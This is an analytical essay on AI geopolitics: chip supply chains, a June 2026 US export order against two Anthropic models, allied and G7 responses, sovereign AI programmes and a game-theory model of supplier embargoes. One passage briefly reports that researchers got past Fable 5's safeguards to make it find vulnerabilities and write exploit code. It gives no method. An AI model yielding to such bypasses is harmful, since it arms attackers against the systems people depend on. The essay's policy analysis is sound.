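AI has made its most visible progress in chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google accelerator. In March 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a small processor core in 12 hours. The processor existed only in simulation and was far simpler than an accelerator, but human teams usually need months for such work.

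The United States also needs the least help with chip design, since Nvidia and its competitors already lead the world. AI could help a leader cut off from its suppliers mainly by quickly redesigning accelerators to use the parts it still had, such as Intel's packaging or ordinary memory.

AI already helps chipmakers find faults on wafers and calculate the patterns on masks. These uses improve yields, but they haven't yet let chipmakers add capacity quickly. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive told investors that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030. CNAS reports that TSMC was running its 3 nm lines above their planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. AI companies had the best models, ample money and an urgent need for chips, so the continuing shortages suggest that AI could not yet cut years from factory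 building.

A supporter of the go-it-alone view can fairly answer that the argument is about superintelligence, not the models of 2026. Superintelligence might find a way to make good chips without EUV, or build factories unlike any that exist today. Nobody can rule that out. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who take superintelligence very seriously, think that how fast a country could build what it designs may depend on its existing industry.

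Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race for industrial dominance. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, while the International Federation of Robotics puts the American share at about 6%. If robots in both countries built more robots, doubling their number every year, the United States would need a head start of about three years to draw level. It could need a shorter head start if it bought robots from Japanese and European companies, which supply most of the industrial robots in American factories today.

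## How partners respond when the leader restricts or pressures them

A leader that would need years to rebuild its supply chain depends on foreign companies to keep selling to it in the meantime. Those companies have less reason to sell if their own countries can't buy the leader's best AI systems. The United States briefly imposed such a restriction in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Allied leaders complained, but chips and chipmaking machines kept arriving, and ASML's sales reached a record in the following quarter.

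### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Since the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual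 remedy.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw minor. It later tested eight other models and found that all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could have got from China.

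On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, that let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The organisations Anthropic named at that point were American and run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable back worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

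### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

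A more basic doubt is whether anything was exported, since a model's weights stay on the company's servers when a customer in Paris asks it a question. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such use under export law, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted it within three weeks. A government planning its use of American AI can't rely much on these legal doubts, because Anthropic complied at once and a lawsuit takes far longer than a shutdown.

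### The reaction at the G7

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the letter. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the host, President Emmanuel Macron, thought it was good that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models but called the order "strictly nationalist". He pleaded with the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch (Newsday, 2026).

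Others drew milder conclusions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, stressed that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have to be strong partners (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*).

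Delegates privately asked for exemptions. Diplomats said several delegations had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick at the opening dinner (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). The partners might be countries or companies. Macron expected progress on wider access to Mythos within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

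It is hard to know whether any of this shortened the ban. Anthropic credits its new safeguards and its work with the government. Rozenshtein, writing on the day the summit opened, thought the administration wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) makes the similar point that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. If foreign countries had any influence, it probably came from their role as buyers. None of these accounts mentions a threat to withhold chips or machines.

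The order also affected foreign researchers, whom American laboratories need as much as hardware. Rozenshtein warned that it could bar some of the people best able to fix the model and deter future recruits. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council sees a chance for Europe, Canada and Asia to hire these researchers, although it admits that France offers few jobs in frontier AI. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

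### Ranking the allies

The June 2026 directive treated the Netherlands and South Korea like any other foreign country. An earlier American rule had been kinder to suppliers. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies and partners, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Preferential access to chips |
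| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel and the Gulf states | Caps on imported computing power |
| Third | Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost no access |

The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies from the United States and certain allies.

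A leader that wants to restrict its AI without losing its suppliers could learn from this design, which put all four of the most important chip suppliers in the first tier. But it caused resentment in the second tier, which included NATO members. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule before its main obligations took effect. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Woodward and Rogoyski write that no successor followed. So the department had no list of allies to exempt when it acted against Anthropic a year later.

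### The Galileo precedent

Satellite navigation shows how allies may respond over a longer period. For years the United States intentionally reduced the accuracy of the Global Positioning System (GPS) for civilians. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that when the whole world depends on something one country controls, even that country's friends will build their own version, because its assurances are never fully credible.

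The Galileo example is less worrying for a leader that expects transformative AI soon. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, and it began offering services in late 2016. If transformative AI arrives before 2029, a similar project would come too late to affect who develops it first. Europeans also kept using GPS throughout, and most of their phones now use both systems. European countries stayed in NATO and went on selling to American companies.

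Matching GPS with Galileo was also much easier than matching frontier AI will be. A navigation satellite lasts more than a decade, and Europe needed only about two dozen. The cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, according to the Epoch AI research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If that growth continued, a country that matched the leading run in 2026 and then kept its budget constant could cover only about 7% of the cost of the leading run in 2029 (1 ÷ 2.4³).

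### What sovereign AI programmes buy

Many governments are spending on sovereign AI anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some of the largest programmes:

| Country or bloc | Money | What it pays for | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Data centres and the Falcon open models | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | Data centres and Arabic-language models | American technology rules |
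| European Union | €200 billion target | Investment in AI, including four or five very large computing centres | Imported accelerators |
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 | Access to American frontier models |

The European target includes private investment that the EU hopes to attract. Each planned computing centre would have about 100,000 processors, so five together would have fewer than the 550,000 accelerators in Colossus 2, a single American site belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

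These programmes also rely on the United States, the country they are meant to guard against. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and about 80% of those partners were American. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips protects a government against losing access to an American cloud, but Washington can still refuse to license the next batch of chips. The French AI and Digital Council says that American data centres in France might help in negotiations but could not stop Washington from switching off the services they run.

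Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. They think smaller countries should aim instead to run models under their own control. A government could run open or licensed models on its own computers for its ministries, hospitals and power grid, at a cost of between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. This is realistic partly because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can build a model about as capable as those released a year earlier.

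European governments disagree about how far to go and how much to spend, according to Euronews (2026). This is the most likely response to restrictions and one of the easiest for the leader to tolerate. American AI companies lose some customers and some chips, but Nvidia, TSMC and ASML get more business.

### Turning to Chinese models

Chinese open models are a quicker fallback, because anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries that fear an American cut-off will probably turn to Chinese AI. Beijing has been encouraging this. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that while the G7 discussed access to American models, China offered developing countries free AI and its top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation.

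Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced a month after the order, shows how useful this fallback was by then. British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. A ministry that lost its American model could therefore have carried on with most office work, but its cyber defenders would have been noticeably worse off. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators to run the model, so a country also needs to have its own data centre or rent one in a friendly country.

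The United States or China could still restrict access to Chinese open models. After reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering limits on them, 179 start-up founders and companies objected, and a group that included Microsoft and Nvidia did so two days later. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and keep enough computing power to run them.

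### Asking for guarantees

Governments can also negotiate a promise of continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies if the supply stops. They compare these terms to the assurances countries seek for energy and weapons.

Britain's experience shows both the value and the weakness of informal arrangements. Its AI Security Institute tests American models before release. The Trump administration had asked American companies to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute, but withdrew the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained its access, but had lost it despite being one of America's closest allies and having some of the world's best evaluators.

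A formal guarantee would be harder to break but could come with conditions. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in its AI partnership with the United States. The United States can make such offers one country at a time, which rewards countries that settle early and leaves the rest with less bargaining power.

### Could the suppliers act together?

TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers give their governments something to offer in return or to withhold. Woodward and Rogoyski name TSMC and ASML among the assets that dependent states could bring to negotiations. Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or have others decide for them. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, later told Euronews that Europe should cooperate with the United States "from a position of strength". *How Middle Powers May Prevent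 the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, goes much further. It proposes a coalition that would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside it, and increase the penalties as any of those countries got closer to superintelligence.

Suppose Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan refused to supply the United States until it guaranteed them access to its AI or accepted limits on its own use of that AI. Taiwan alone could cause most of the immediate damage by blocking exports of finished accelerators. A Korean ban on memory would take about two months longer to affect American customers, because accelerators take time to package and test.

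Dutch and Japanese bans would do little harm in the first months, but they would make it much harder for the United States to replace what it had lost from Taiwan and Korea. The coalition would want to protect TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are among ASML's biggest customers, so a Dutch ban would fall on Intel, Micron and the American plants of TSMC and Samsung. A Japanese ban on wafers and the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers put on them would fall on the same companies and plants.

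Any one of the four suppliers could cause a shortage on its own, but they need each other because the United States could easily punish one of them and would find it harder to punish all four.

### Why a joint threat would probably fail

Taiwan could act fastest but has the most to lose. It relies on American weapons and possible American intervention to deter a Chinese invasion, and an embargo would antagonise the United States and weaken the silicon shield. The other three also rely on American protection. All four countries' chip industries need American technology, so Washington could respond with an embargo of its own.

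A government can refuse export licences, but TSMC's and ASML's managers would also lobby against a ban that cut them off from their best customers, and the companies' share prices would fall. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. Dubach points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that ASML gives Europe a powerful position in chipmaking, while much of the rest of what Europe needs for AI is outside its control.

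A dispute between Japan and South Korea, both American allies, provides some evidence of how withholding supplies works in practice. In July 2019, during an argument about compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Korean factories kept running, and their owners found other sources for some of the materials and helped Korean companies develop substitutes. Japanese chemical companies lost business that they had held for years. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 after relations improved. It never imposed a complete ban, so the case is weak evidence of what a full embargo would do.

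### A payoff table for two suppliers

A simple game shows why suppliers might fail to act together even if all would gain. Suppliers A and B each choose whether to supply the leader or withhold. The leader can force a supplier that withholds alone to give in, but it bargains if both withhold.

In an ordinary dispute over access to models, a guarantee is worth 4 to each supplier and each loses 2 in a confrontation, so each gains 2 if both withhold. A supplier that withholds alone loses 6 through retaliation and lost sales. The other supplier gains 3 because the leader rewards it with orders and lower tariffs.

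Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. In the last column, each supplier also expects to lose 10 if the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage, which only joint action can prevent.

| Choices | Ordinary dispute | Both fear a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both supply | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| A withholds, B supplies | −6, 3 | −16, −7 |
| A supplies, B withholds | 3, −6 | −7, −16 |
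| Both withhold | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the ordinary dispute, each supplier does better by supplying, whatever the other does. If B withholds, A gets 3 by supplying and 2 by withholding. If B supplies, A gets 0 by supplying and −6 by withholding. Both therefore supply, although both would prefer the outcome in which both withhold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits what happened in June 2026, when allies asked for exemptions and kept up deliveries.

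Fear of a decisive advantage changes the game. If B withholds, A now gets 2 by withholding and only −7 by supplying, so neither wants to break ranks once both have committed. But withholding alone is still the worst outcome, so each has to trust the other. Let D be the loss from the leader's decisive advantage and q the probability A gives to B withholding. A should withhold if

2q − (6 + D)(1 − q) ≥ (3 − D)q − D(1 − q)

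which simplifies to q ≥ 6/(5 + D). With D at 10, A needs to be at least 40% sure of B. With D at 5 it needs to be 60% sure, and if D is below 1, no amount of trust is enough. Larger groups need more trust. If all four suppliers had to hold firm and D were 10, each would have to be about 74% sure of each of the other three (0.74³ ≈ 0.4), assuming they decide independently.

The numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. The most important is how much the suppliers fear American dominance, which may not be much. Taiwan would probably welcome a decisive American advantage if the alternative were a Chinese one, which would make its D negative. The Netherlands might worry more about an unaccountable superpower, but it would be very unlikely to risk a confrontation without Taiwan.

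### When suppliers would have to act

A visible threshold would make it easier for suppliers to cooperate with each other. If an American laboratory announced that AI had taken over all its research, every supplier would see the news on the same day and know that the others had seen it. Governments could also agree in advance to suspend export licences automatically after such an event, so that none had to act first.

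An embargo works slowly because the leader keeps its existing chips. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, stopping deliveries a year before the leader reaches transformative AI leaves it with 60% less computing power than it would have had. The reduction is 20% if deliveries stop three months before, and 7% if they stop one month before. Suppliers would lose most of their leverage if they waited until they were all convinced of the danger, so they would have to act while it was still uncertain, when they would find it hardest to agree.

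This gives a leader some reason to share its models freely until it has the chips it needs, then keep the decisive system to itself. Suppliers who expected that would want guarantees beforehand, or a share of the computing power located in their own countries.

Partners can also respond by selling more to China, which suits their companies better than an embargo. Before the Évian summit, Macron held a call with China, and Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fortune (2026) that Macron was trying to play China off against the United States. A looser Dutch or Korean policy on exports to China would bring in revenue, and a government could introduce it gradually, without a public break with Washington. Looser exports are therefore a more believable threat than an embargo, though the MATCH Act would limit this option for toolmakers. They would also directly hurt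 a frontier-first strategy by letting the main rival catch up sooner.
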